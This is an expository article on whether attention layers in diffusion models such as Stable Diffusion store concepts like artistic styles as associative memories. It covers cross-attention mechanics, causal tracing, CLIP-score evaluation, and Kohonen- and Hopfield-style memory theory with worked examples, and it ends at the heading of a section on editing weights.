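# Whether attention layers in diffusion models store concepts as an associative memory, and what editing them shows about where knowledge sits in deep networks

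## How text-to-image diffusion models work and what it means to store a concept

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. It starts from a grid of random noise and removes the noise in many small steps until an image remains. For the prompt "a house in the style of Van Gogh", a good model produces a swirling sky and thick, visible strokes. The model learns this style during training, which changes only the network's weights, the hundreds of millions of numbers that determine what each layer computes. Some of the weights therefore hold the style, and the question is which ones do.

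Researchers disagree about where a diffusion model stores a concept. Some think it is stored in a few entries of particular layers, especially the layers that take in the prompt. Others think it is spread across much of the network. Most of the evidence comes from Stable Diffusion, a family of openly published models that began in 2022. Its versions 1.x, 2.x and XL share one basic design. The dispute matters to developers who want to delete a living artist's style from a model, because changing a few weights might delete the style or only block the usual way of calling it up.

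### One prompt, from words to picture

Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) set out the design behind Stable Diffusion in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. The design saves computation mainly by doing all the denoising on compressed images instead of pixels. An autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to compress images and restore them, first turns each training image into a much smaller grid of numbers called the latent image. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card*, the autoencoder in version 1 shrinks each side by a factor of 8 and keeps four numbers per position. A 512 by 512 colour image, which has 786,432 numbers, becomes a 64 by 64 by 4 latent image, which has 16,384.

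The prompt goes through a separate network, the text encoder. Stable Diffusion 1.x uses the text half of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and captions so that a picture and a matching caption get similar vectors. The developers kept this encoder frozen while they trained the rest. It splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns one vector for each. The denoising network receives all of these vectors rather than a single average. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, describe the encoder as 12 blocks in which attention runs one way, so each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it. In the Van Gogh prompt, the vector at "Gogh" can therefore carry the whole phrase, while the vector at "house" carries nothing about the painter. Because CLIP was trained on pictures as well as text, the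 vector at "Gogh" may already contain some information about how the paintings look, which makes the text encoder another candidate for where the concept is stored.

The denoising network is a U-Net. During training it sees latents of real images with noise mixed in:

$$z_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here $z_0$ is the clean latent, $\epsilon$ is random Gaussian noise, and $\alpha_t$ falls as the step number $t$ rises, so that almost only noise is left at the last step. The U-Net takes $z_t$, the step number and the text vectors $c$, and outputs a prediction $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)$ of the noise. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimize the average of $\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\rVert^2$. Generation starts from pure noise. At each step, the U-Net predicts the noise and the program removes part of it; CompVis used 50 steps in its evaluations.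 The weights stay the same throughout, while the activations, the intermediate numbers that the layers compute for a given prompt and noise sample, change from step to step.

One more device, classifier-free guidance, makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. At each step the U-Net makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and the program exaggerates the difference. The notebook *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive* codes the rule as

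$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)+s\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\bigr]$$

with $s$ as the guidance scale, which the model card's sample code sets to 7.5. (Basu and colleagues start from the prompted prediction instead, and on their convention the same setting is 6.5.) To make the promptless prediction usable, the developers withheld the text from 10% of training examples in versions 1.3 and 1.4. Guidance matters for anyone who tampers with the network: a change that shifts only the prompted prediction shifts the combined one by 7.5 times as much, so a modest intervention can have a large visible effect.

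After the last step, the autoencoder's decoder turns the finished latent back into pixels.

### The layers of the denoising network

A U-Net shrinks the latent grid through down-blocks, passes it through a mid-block, and enlarges it through up-blocks. Basu and colleagues count 70 layers in Stable Diffusion's U-Net. ResNet layers use convolutions, which compute the features at each position from that position and its near neighbours. They handle texture and edges well and receive no text input. Self-attention layers let every position use information from every other position, which helps the left half of a roof match the right half. Small fully connected layers process each position separately.

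Cross-attention layers are the only ones that receive the text vectors. *Finding NeMo* (2024) counts 16 of them in Stable Diffusion: six in the down-blocks, one in the mid-block and nine in the up-blocks. Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write the operation as

$$\mathrm{CrossAttn}(z,c)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V\,W_O,\qquad Q=zW_Q,\quad K=cW_K,\quad V=cW_V$$

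The matrix $z$ holds the image features, with one row for each of $N$ grid positions, and $c$ holds the text vectors, with one row for each of $L$ tokens. $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned weight matrices. Multiplying $z$ by $W_Q$ gives the queries $Q$, one per image position. Multiplying $c$ by $W_K$ and $W_V$ gives the keys $K$ and values $V$, one of each per token. The product $QK^{\top}$ scores how well each position's query matches each token's key, and dividing by the square root of $d_k$, the length of a key, keeps the scores in a workable range. The softmax turns the scores at each position into positive weights that add up to one. Each position then receives the average of the token values under those weights, $W_O$ converts this average into image features, and the layer adds the result to the existing features. A real layer runs several of these attention heads in parallel.

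Bae and colleagues regroup the formula into two parts. The softmax part sets how much each position takes from each token, and it changes throughout denoising as the picture takes shape. The other part, the output-value matrix $W_{OV}=W_VW_O$, maps a text vector directly to the features that the head adds to the image, and it stays fixed during generation. In their interpretation, the softmax part determines where a word acts, and the output-value matrix alone translates meaning into visual content.

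An earlier experiment supports most, but not all, of this division between where and what. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, worked with Imagen, a Google model that also uses cross-attention. They plotted the softmax weights for each word and found that pixels of a bear gave high weight to "bear". They then saved the weights from one run and used them in a second run with the same starting noise and one word changed. When they changed "lemon cake" to another kind of cake, the new cake kept the old composition; without the saved weights, the picture had an unrelated structure. But when they kept a bicycle's weights in place through every step and changed the word to "car", the output was still a bicycle, although the values came from the prompt with "car" in it. This single example shows that the pattern of attention can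 carry enough information about shape to override the word, so the output-value matrix does not determine by itself what appears.

Newer models replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, which cuts the latent into patches and passes them through a stack of transformer blocks. Some of these models, such as PixArt-α, keep cross-attention. Stable Diffusion 3, introduced by Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, instead joins the text and image tokens into one sequence and runs a single attention operation over all of them, with separate weight matrices for the two kinds of token. *TIDE* (2026) describes this joint attention as the design of most leading models. Image tokens still draw on text tokens and on each other, but text tokens now draw on image tokens as well. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation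 in Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that each cross-attention layer in a U-Net gets the same text vectors, straight from the encoder, while each block in a joint-attention model gets text vectors that the earlier blocks have already altered. The vectors for "Van Gogh" therefore change from block to block, so a method that rewrites a layer's response to a fixed text vector does not carry over directly.

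### Two positions on where a concept sits

The argument that particular layers store concepts starts from the U-Net's architecture. Text enters the U-Net only through cross-attention, so the painter's name has to take effect there first. The output-value matrix maps the name's vector to a specific set of image features, much as an associative memory returns a stored output when it gets the matching input. Bae and colleagues argue for a precise version of this idea. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, they find that each concept occupies a limited set of directions inside the output-value matrices, with partial overlap between related styles such as Van Gogh's and Monet's, and that switching those directions off removes the concept from the pictures.

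The opposing argument is that a cross-attention layer can do too little to hold a whole concept, because it adds only a mixture of a few dozen text-derived vectors at each position. Making strokes that bend around a chimney and agree with the strokes beside them takes convolutions and self-attention. Basu and colleagues looked for the responsible layers in Stable Diffusion 1.x by causal tracing, which damages the prompt and then restores one layer at a time. They found that many layers in the U-Net could bring an attribute back, including ResNet and self-attention layers but not most cross-attention layers, and that the set differed for style, objects, colour and action. In the text encoder, however, they found a single decisive component, so even the best-known statement of the distributed view includes one sharply localised site.

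Part of the conflict over whether knowledge is local or distributed comes from measuring at different scales, by weight or by layer. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, scored individual weights in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and proposed that a small number of them hold each concept. Those weights could still be scattered over dozens of layers, so the same concept could be local when measured by weight and distributed when measured by layer.

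The number of blocks involved also depends on the concept. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, withheld the artist's name from chosen blocks of PixArt-α and found that suppressing Picasso's style typically took 6 to 8 blocks, while Van Gogh's took around 12. Papers still disagree about whether memorisation of training images is localised. *Finding DoRI* (2025) rejects that assumption, while *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) affirms it in its title.

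### Four tests of "stored here"

The other source of conflict is the meaning of "stored". Researchers have used at least four tests for it, often without distinguishing them, and a component that passes one test can fail another.

Causal tracing tests whether restoring one part of a network is sufficient to bring back a concept. Basu and colleagues replaced the vector for "Van Gogh" with a noisy one, ran the model, and copied in one layer's activations from a run with the original vector. If Van Gogh's brushstrokes return, that layer's activations were enough to produce them. But those activations depend on everything upstream of the layer. A layer that only passes on a signal will do well on this test, because the copied activations already contain the signal.

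Nguyen and colleagues also tested the reverse, necessity, by setting chosen weights to zero and checking whether the model could still generate the concept. Weights that only pass the concept along will also seem necessary, since zeroing them stops the signal. Weights that do store the concept can seem unnecessary if the network keeps a second copy. Outside image generation, *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) found that silencing any one unit of a certain type left the transformer's prediction error practically unchanged, but silencing all of them together raised it by 0.65 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of that error). Either many redundant copies or a single code spread thinly over all the units would produce this result, and deleting units one at a time cannot distinguish between the two.

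Editability is the test with the most obvious commercial use. Basu and colleagues used a formula, without training, to compute a new version of one weight matrix in the text encoder, so that a caption naming an unwanted style would produce the encoder's output for a different caption. The style disappeared from the pictures. This shows that the matrix lies on the path from word to image, but it is weaker evidence that the matrix stored the look of the style. Nguyen and colleagues cite work on language models in which edits also succeeded at layers that tracing had not identified, and conclude that tracing and editing may measure different things.

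Readability requires only that an observer can detect the concept in a component. *ConceptAttention* (2025) detects concepts in joint-attention transformers by adding extra vectors for words such as "cat" and "sky". These vectors absorb information from the image without influencing it. Comparing them with the output at each image patch gives a map of where the cat is. The map shows that the layer contains this information, but not which weights put it there or whether later layers use it.

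A component can pass all four tests without being a store. A light switch passes similar tests, even though the light comes from the lamp. Repairing a broken switch restores the light, taking the switch out of the circuit turns the light off, and replacing it with a dimmer changes the light. The switch's position also shows whether the lamp is on.

A control site is a place in the network where intervening changes a concept in the image, whether or not the knowledge of how the concept looks is stored there. Cross-attention layers could well be control sites. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* hypothesizes that the shallow ones act as bottlenecks where the text determines the subject and layout, and that deeper layers then mainly refine the picture. If that is right, a shallow layer might pass every test for Van Gogh's style even though the weights that form the strokes are elsewhere.

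A harder test would be whether an edit at the site can produce a look that the rest of the network could not otherwise make. Most published edits only redirect one concept to another that the model can already draw, or to something generic, and a control site is enough to test those.

### Measuring whether the concept is in the picture

All of these experiments need some way to decide whether an image contains the concept, and since they generate thousands of images, researchers usually leave the decision to the CLIP score. *CLIPScore* (2021) introduced it for a different job, grading image captions without human-written captions to compare them with. CLIP converts the picture into a vector $v$ and the text into a vector $c$, and the score is

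$$2.5\times\max\bigl(\cos(c,v),\,0\bigr)$$

which can run from 0 to 2.5. The values of 0.2 to 0.3 that are common in work on diffusion models look like the bare cosine, without the factor of 2.5.

Differences between good and bad results are small on this scale. When Basu and colleagues edited a model so that "the President of the US" produced Joe Biden instead of Donald Trump, the score for the old answer fell only from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score for the new one rose only from 0.22 to 0.29. To decide which layers counted as restoring a concept, they set a threshold based on people's yes-or-no judgements of ten prompts for each attribute.

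The main weakness of the formula is that it compares one picture with one text and leaves out the picture from before the edit. If an intervention strengthens Van Gogh's style until the canvas is all swirls and the house is gone, the score against the words "Van Gogh" can still rise, because the image has moved toward those words and the score doesn't measure whether the house remains. The cakes of Hertz and colleagues are a milder case. Without the transplanted attention weights, the picture could match the new prompt well and still lose the whole original composition.

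When the aim is to erase a concept, Basu and colleagues count a low score as a successful edit, but a model that has broken down and produces incoherent images would also score low. In Stable Diffusion 1.x, the measure may also share the blind spots of the text encoder under study, because that encoder is itself a CLIP model.

Some later work supplements or replaces CLIP with other measures. Zarei and colleagues considered CLIP less reliable for artistic style and used a metric built for comparing styles. For other concepts, they also used LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, to check whether the concept was present. Nguyen and colleagues ran an image classifier on the generated images and reported its accuracy separately for the erased class and the other classes. Erasing "chain saw" from Stable Diffusion 1.4 lowered the classifier's accuracy on chain saws from 69% to zero,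 but it also lowered accuracy on the other classes from 79.2% to 69.2%. A CLIP score against the words "chain saw" would not have shown the second drop.

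## The theory that network layers act as associative memories

The idea that a layer stores Van Gogh's style as one association among many is based on a model of memory from 1972. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, and Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, each described a single matrix that holds many pairs of vectors. Anderson was modelling groups of neurons, in which the strength of a connection changes in proportion to the product of the activities of the two cells it joins. Kohonen worked out the algebra without modelling the brain. Theorists now use the same algebra to describe the weight matrices of transformers, and the argument that cross-attention layers store concepts relies heavily on it.

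### Two concepts in one matrix

Let $k_i$ be the stored inputs and $v_i$ the stored outputs. (The letters do not refer here to the keys and values of attention.) Up to a constant, Kohonen's memory is the sum

$$W=\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}$$

Each term is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the $a$-th number of $v_i$ times the $b$-th number of $k_i$. Multiplying $W$ by a stored input $k_j$ gives

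$$Wk_j=v_j\,(k_j\cdot k_j)+\sum_{i\neq j}v_i\,(k_i\cdot k_j)$$

If $k_j$ has length one, the first term is the output stored with it. The remaining terms are interference, which Kohonen called crosstalk. They add every other stored output, scaled by the overlap between its input and $k_j$. The interference is zero when all the inputs are perpendicular to each other.

Take a toy memory with two painters. Van Gogh has the input $k_1=(1,0)$ and the output $v_1=(1,0)$, and Monet has the input $k_2=(0.6,0.8)$ and the output $v_2=(0,1)$. Both inputs have length one, and their overlap is $k_1\cdot k_2=0.6$. The sum of outer products is

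$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad Wk_1=(1,\,0.6),\qquad Wk_2=(0.6,\,1)$$

So a request for Van Gogh returns Van Gogh's output plus 0.6 of Monet's, and the 0.6 is just the overlap of the inputs.

Kohonen and Ruohonen (1973) removed this interference by choosing the matrix differently. They looked for the $W$ that minimizes the total squared error between $Wk_i$ and $v_i$, which has a direct formula. In the toy memory it gives

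$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.75\\0&1.25\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying by $k_2$ gives $0.6-0.75\times0.8=0$ in the first place and $1.25\times0.8=1$ in the second, so the memory returns Monet exactly, and it does the same for Van Gogh. The negative entry cancels the part of Monet's input that overlaps with Van Gogh's. The inputs now only have to be linearly independent, meaning that no input is a weighted sum of the others, rather than perpendicular.

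That condition still limits the memory, because a space of $d$ dimensions can hold at most $d$ independent inputs. Suppose we add a third painter at $(0,1)$. That vector equals $(k_2-0.6\,k_1)/0.8$, so the matrix already maps it to $(-0.75,\,1.25)$, whatever output we want. A better matrix could spread the error over all three painters but in general could not recall all three exactly.

Such a memory stores each association as an outer product, which in a large memory changes nearly every weight in the matrix. Kohonen showed that a random sample of the entries is enough for recall, with some noise. One of his simulations stored two patterns on a grid of 140 elements, superimposed in the same 4,000 randomly placed connections, where a full matrix would have 19,600. A fragment of a stored pattern brought back most of the rest. This is in tension with Nguyen and colleagues' suggestion that a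 few individual weights hold each concept. Zeroing a few weights in an outer-product memory should slightly blur many concepts, unless the stored vectors consist mostly of zeros. Adding an outer product can change a chosen association, but it also disturbs every concept with an overlapping input, so formulas for editing weights need terms that protect the other concepts.

### How training could produce such a matrix

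Nobody adds up outer products by hand when training a network, but gradient descent does something close to it. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, studied a matrix between fixed input vectors and fixed output vectors, trained to predict the right output. The gradient is a sum of outer products, each weighted by the gap between the predicted and the true probability of a pair. After any number of steps, the matrix therefore has the form

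$$W=\alpha_0W_0+\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,v_jk_i^{\top}$$

where $W_0$ is the random starting matrix and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the strength that training has given to the pair. In high dimensions the starting matrix contributes almost nothing to the score of any particular pair. Interference also shrinks, because two random vectors in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt d$. In 1,000 dimensions that is roughly 0.03, compared with 0.6 for the two painters above.

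Bietti and colleagues then looked for these memories in a small transformer trained on sequences of characters from a 65-character vocabulary. Most characters followed the letter-pair statistics of Shakespeare's text, but a few pairs changed from one sequence to the next, so the model needed both permanent knowledge and information from the current sequence. With a fixed set of changing characters, a two-layer transformer predicted the changing pairs with over 99% accuracy, against about 55% for one layer. To see how the weights stored this information, the researchers simplified the model, froze the embeddings and several matrices at random values, and worked out in advance which pairs each remaining matrix should store. They then measured how well each matrix recalled its pairs during training. The model learned the permanent letter pairs before the associations that direct attention.

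This is good evidence that training can write associative memories into attention weights, but the conditions were favourable. The experimenters had designed the task and knew what to look for, and the vectors on both sides of each matrix stayed fixed. In Stable Diffusion 1.x, the text encoder stayed frozen while the U-Net learned, but the image features on the output side changed during training. The outer-product form is expected in any network, because the gradient of a linear layer is always a sum of outer products of its inputs with error signals. It takes further evidence to show that the stored outputs mean something, such as the look of a painter's strokes.

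A linear memory also cannot store a separate output for a combination of two inputs because, as Bietti and colleagues point out, $W(k_1+k_2)$ has to equal $Wk_1+Wk_2$. Given the sum of a vector for "house" and a vector for "Van Gogh", it returns house features plus Van Gogh features, with nothing about how Van Gogh painted houses. In Stable Diffusion, either the text encoder has to combine the words beforehand or nonlinear layers have to combine the features afterwards.

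### How many associations fit

A matrix with $d$ rows and $d$ columns can recall at most $d$ arbitrary pairs exactly, which seems few for $d^2$ parameters. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) shows that it can store many more under a looser definition of recall. The possible outputs form a fixed list, and the reply only has to match the correct output better than any other on the list. The two-painter memory passes this test even with the simple sum, since the reply $(1,0.6)$ scores 1 against Van Gogh's output and 0.6 against Monet's.

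Under this rule, they prove that a linear memory built as Kohonen's sum can hold about $d^2$ associations, up to logarithmic factors. A rough estimate shows why the limit grows as $d^2$. For random vectors, each unwanted pair changes a wrong answer's score by about $1/d$, and is equally likely to raise or lower it. With $N$ pairs, these changes mostly cancel and leave about $\sqrt N/d$, which stays below the right answer's score of 1 as long as $N$ is well below $d^2$. In 1,000 dimensions, the limit therefore rises from a thousand pairs recalled exactly towards a million, less the logarithmic factors.

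The theorem assumes that all vectors are random points on a sphere and that no two inputs share an output. If many inputs share outputs, the capacity can fall to about $d$. Perpendicular inputs also limit it to $d$, because at most $d$ vectors can be mutually perpendicular; the larger capacity requires inputs that overlap a little. A matrix of rank $m$, such as the output-value matrix of an attention head, has a capacity of about $md$.

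Transformers also contain multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), pairs of fully connected layers with a nonlinear function between them. Nichani and colleagues prove that an MLP with $m$ hidden units can store about $md$ associations, again up to logarithmic factors, and since it has $2md$ weights, its capacity is close to its parameter count. In their construction, the output is approximately

$$F(k_j)\approx\sum_i v_i\,(k_i\cdot k_j)^p$$

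for some power $p$. Raising the overlaps to a power leaves the matching input at 1 and pushes the others towards zero. With $p=5$, the interference between the two painters would drop from 0.6 to about 0.08.

They checked the scaling by training both kinds of memory on lists of random associations. For each network size, they lengthened the list and recorded the longest one on which accuracy was at least 99%. The length of this list grew roughly with $d^2$ for the linear memory and with $md$ for the MLP. They also prove that no other design can do much better, because choosing one of $M$ outputs independently for each of $N$ inputs takes $N\log_2M$ bits, which the weights must store.

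Nichani and colleagues got better evidence about where facts are stored by combining the two kinds of memory in one transformer. The model had to complete facts, such as "France, capital" with "Paris", when the subject and relation were scattered among irrelevant tokens. The researchers constructed two solutions by hand, both with perfect accuracy. In one, the output-value matrices hold the facts. They map "France" to a sum of all answers about France and "capital" to a sum of all capitals, and "Paris" scores highest because it is in both sums. In the other, attention picks out the subject and relation and copies them to an MLP, which holds the facts. When the researchers trained models on 32 subjects and 32 relations, they could shrink the MLP and enlarge attention, or the reverse, and keep accuracy near 100%, provided that attention stayed large enough to find the relevant tokens.

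The first solution supports Bae and colleagues' view of the output-value matrix by showing that, in theory, such a matrix can hold learned facts. But an MLP can hold the same facts and produce the same answers, so researchers cannot tell from a model's performance whether it uses the matrix or the MLP.

The theorems also apply only loosely to images. The text vectors for Van Gogh and Monet probably overlap more than random vectors do, and different phrases can produce the same style, which breaks the assumption of distinct outputs. A larger mismatch is that a U-Net does not replace the output of cross-attention with the nearest item on a list. An output of $(1,0.6)$ enters the image features unchanged, including the Monet component, unless a later layer suppresses it. The old limit of $d$ exact pairs may therefore be a better guide here than $d^2$.

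### Memories built to order

Several recent papers use formulas to construct MLPs that store a given set of facts, so the location of the knowledge is known. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) addresses a weakness in Nichani and colleagues' guarantee, which can fall short of the theoretical optimum by a factor on the order of $\log^{11}F$ for $F$ facts. With natural logarithms and no other constants, that factor is over a billion for a thousand facts. Trained MLPs do far better. Dugan and colleagues' MLP maps each input to a short code, then expands the code linearly into the output. It needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the earlier construction.

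They also found that the arrangement of the outputs matters. Suppose the list holds the outputs $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$ and the memory should select the first. Returning $(1,0)$ fails because it scores 1 against the first output and 2 against the second. Returning $(-1,0)$ works because the scores are $-1$ and $-2$. The best vector for a layer to return therefore need not resemble the output it stands for, so comparing a layer's output with the expected answer may not reveal a stored concept.

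*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by a largely overlapping team, closed the gap with a construction that stores $F$ facts in a number of parameters proportional to $F\log F$, the best possible rate for random vectors. A Hebbian memory is their name for Kohonen's sum, after the idea that connections strengthen when two cells are active together. In experiments, the smallest version needed 10 to 104 times fewer parameters than Nichani and colleagues' construction, though still 6 to 10 times more than an MLP trained by gradient descent. When the inputs or outputs are close together, the number of parameters needed rises by a factor that they can calculate, so on this account telling Van Gogh from Monet takes more parameters than telling Van Gogh from a bicycle.

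Garcia and colleagues also found that a memory that passes every test on its own can still fail inside a transformer. Attention never gives the memory the exact input it stored, because a little of the surrounding text gets mixed in. The MLP therefore has to score the right answer well above the alternatives, and the full model's accuracy lagged until the MLP did so.

Because the facts were confined to one MLP, the team could edit them by building a new MLP and swapping it in. They changed 10% of the book-and-author facts in a one-layer transformer, then scored the result on whether the model produced the new facts, including when prompts were paraphrased, and kept the unedited facts. Swapping the MLP scored 0.999 out of 1. AlphaEdit, the best existing method for editing weights, scored 0.550, even though the facts were in the MLP by design. A mediocre edit is therefore weak evidence that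 knowledge is stored elsewhere, at least when the edit changes many facts at once.

Spreading facts over all the hidden units is efficient but not necessary for recall. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) uses an MLP with three hidden units reserved for every possible pair of subject and answer. It also achieves perfect recall, but it needs a much wider layer. Removing hidden units one at a time would reveal sharply localised facts in this MLP and hardly any in Garcia and colleagues'. Garcia and colleagues argue that large language models resemble the spread-out design, because measurements show that these models store facts at close to the optimal rate, which a memory with separate units for each fact cannot do. That evidence comes from text models and does not settle whether image models store facts the same way.

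### Three things called memory

So far "memory" has meant weights that link inputs to outputs. Papers on attention and on diffusion also use the word in two other ways, and the differences matter for any claim about where a concept is located.

| Use of the word | What the memory stores | Where it is | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight memory | Pairs learned in training | A weight matrix or an MLP | During training, or when someone edits the weights |
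| Context retrieval | Vectors for the tokens now in the layer | Attention keys and values | With every new input |
| Whole-model memory | Training images | All the weights of the denoiser together | During training |

Context retrieval comes from the Hopfield network, a model from 1982 in which a network starts from a damaged pattern and moves step by step to the nearest stored one. The stored patterns are attractors, states towards which nearby states move. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, devised a version for continuous vectors. If the columns of $X$ are the stored patterns and $\xi$ is the current state, one step is

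$$\xi^{\text{new}}=X\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta X^{\top}\xi)$$

where a larger $\beta$ makes the choice among patterns sharper. This is the formula for attention with $\xi$ as the query, the stored patterns as both keys and values, and $\beta=1/\sqrt{d_k}$. As *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) spells out, the plain match holds for a single head whose projection matrices leave the vectors unchanged. Ramsauer and colleagues extend it to ordinary attention by putting the learned projections back in.

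The example of the two painters shows how this differs from a weight memory. Suppose a prompt contains both names, the layer computes the keys $k_1$ and $k_2$ and the values $v_1$ and $v_2$ from the toy example, and an image position has the query $k_1$. The scores are 1 and 0.6. With $\beta=1$, the softmax weights are 0.60 and 0.40, so the output is $(0.60,0.40)$. With $\beta=10$, the output is $(0.98,0.02)$, close to Van Gogh alone. Deleting "Monet" from the prompt removes Monet's pair from this memory, but it changes no weights, and the model can paint like Monet as well as before.

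Ramsauer and colleagues prove that the number of patterns their network can store grows exponentially with the dimension. In attention, this capacity limits how many tokens can share a context before retrieval confuses them, not how much knowledge a layer can hold. The capacity is also large only in high dimensions. For one worked case in 20 dimensions, their formula guarantees only about seven patterns. Real attention heads don't usually retrieve a single pattern, either. In the language models they examined, heads in the first layers mostly averaged over all the tokens, and heads in higher layers averaged over some of them.

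Researchers have also proposed layers whose stored patterns are learned in training and then stay the same for every input. These layers retrieve patterns from their weights instead of the context. The cross-attention in Stable Diffusion has no such fixed patterns, since its keys and values come from the prompt.

Whole-model memory concerns the denoiser as a single system. The training objective described earlier has a known best solution for a finite set of training images. Leaving the prompt aside, the ideal denoiser would estimate the clean latent as

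$$\hat z_0=\sum_i w_i x_i,\qquad w_i\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z_t-\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_i\rVert^2}{2(1-\alpha_t)}\right)$$

where the $x_i$ are the latents of the training images. The weights are again a softmax, now over training images instead of tokens. As the noise falls, one weight approaches 1 and the process ends at a training image, so the training images are the attractors. A network that reached this solution would only ever reproduce its training set. Real models fall short of it and produce new pictures, and theorists use this picture of memory to study how copying gives way to generalisation. It has no bearing on which layer holds a style, though it returns with the evidence on memorised images.

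Calling attention layers a "memory bank" can mean that their weights link Van Gogh's name to his brushwork, or that they look up vectors from the current prompt. Both can be true of the same layer. In cross-attention, the softmax retrieves information from the prompt by selecting the token "Gogh". The output-value matrix then turns that token's vector into image features, and may do so using an association stored in its weights. Only the claim about weights concerns what the model learned about Van Gogh, because the retrieval formula also holds for an untrained layer.

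### Hopfield networks in recent work on diffusion

Two papers from 2026 apply Hopfield theory to the attention layers of diffusion models, and both study retrieval among current activations. Kim (2026), in *Guidance Ends When Reading Ends*, treats the keys and values as the stored patterns. In a U-Net's cross-attention, these patterns are all text tokens, while in joint attention they also include image tokens. Kim compares ordinary attention with a sparse version, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero and so comes closer to retrieving one token. Pushing the layer's output away from the ordinary result and towards the sparse one improves the image. Kim explains this improvement by arguing that, under the theory's conditions, the difference between the two results points towards the best-matching token.

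Kim also replaced the prompt with a different one partway through generation. In Stable Diffusion XL, the original prompt had determined about 90% of the outcome by the midpoint. In the diffusion transformers, attention from image to text dropped within the first few steps and then levelled off. Kim's method therefore pushes only during the early steps. These measurements show when the network takes information from the prompt, but not whether the knowledge of Van Gogh's strokes is in cross-attention, in the convolutions or spread across both.

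Cho, Han and Jin (2026), in *Balancing Fidelity and Diversity in Diffusion Models via Symmetric Attention Decomposition*, come closer to mixing the two senses. They study self-attention in Stable Diffusion XL, where the text does not enter directly, and treat the matrix of attention scores as the memory:

$$QK^{\top}=X\,(W_QW_K^{\top})\,X^{\top}$$

$X$ holds the features of the image being generated, while $W_QW_K^{\top}$ is learned in training and then fixed. Training determines how strongly one feature associates with another, but the memory is formed anew from the current image features. Cho and colleagues distinguish their account from that of Ramsauer and colleagues, which describes the retrieval of tokens, and from that of Bietti and colleagues, which places memories in the parameters.

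The score matrix can be split into a symmetric part, which defines a Hopfield energy and hence stable states, and a remainder that moves the features without changing that energy. Across 10,000 images, a measure of stability correlated at about 0.30 with an automatic score for visual appeal and at about −0.30 with the variety of the images. Its correlation with the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, was close to zero.

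Strengthening the remainder raised the average score on ImageReward, a model of human preferences, from 0.546 to 0.576 at a mild setting and lowered it to 0.338 at the strongest. The lowest-scoring fifth of images gained up to 0.53, and the highest-scoring fifth lost between 0.10 and 0.19. Some of that difference would appear under any disturbance, because images picked for extreme scores tend to score closer to the average on a second try. Even if strengthening the remainder caused the whole difference, the result would mean that attention can settle into an incoherent mixture of features and that a small change can move it out of that state. The memory here holds relations between parts of one unfinished image.

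### Any matrix is a memory of something

The weight-memory account has a weakness that no capacity theorem removes: it fits every matrix. One can write any matrix at all as a sum of outer products,

$$W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_ir_i^{\top}$$

with perpendicular inputs $r_i$, perpendicular outputs $u_i$ and strengths $\sigma_i$. These are the matrix's singular directions and singular values. By Kohonen's criterion this is a memory without interference, and the decomposition exists just as well for a matrix of random numbers in a network that has never processed a picture.

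Garcia and colleagues prove that any MLP is also exactly equivalent to a Hebbian memory of a set of examples, once they correct for correlations among its hidden features and provided the examples are varied enough for that correction to exist. But in the theorem, the stored output for each example is whatever the MLP returns for it, so the theorem holds even for an untrained MLP. They treat the theorem as a tool for designing better memories, and they say their analysis so far covers constructed MLPs in one-layer transformers. Nichani and colleagues likewise leave open whether larger models use anything like their constructions.

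Capacity results can show that a layer has too few parameters to store everything it would have to hold, but not that a layer with enough room contains a particular concept. The least-squares matrix from the toy example maps $(1,0)$ to $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$ to $(0,1)$, and we called it a memory of Van Gogh and Monet. It also maps $(0,1)$ to $(-0.75,1.25)$, so we could equally call it a memory of that pair and the first pair. The matrix's four entries are the same under either description, so to choose between them we would have to know which inputs the network actually receives and what the later layers do with the outputs.

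## Rewriting the weights that read the prompt

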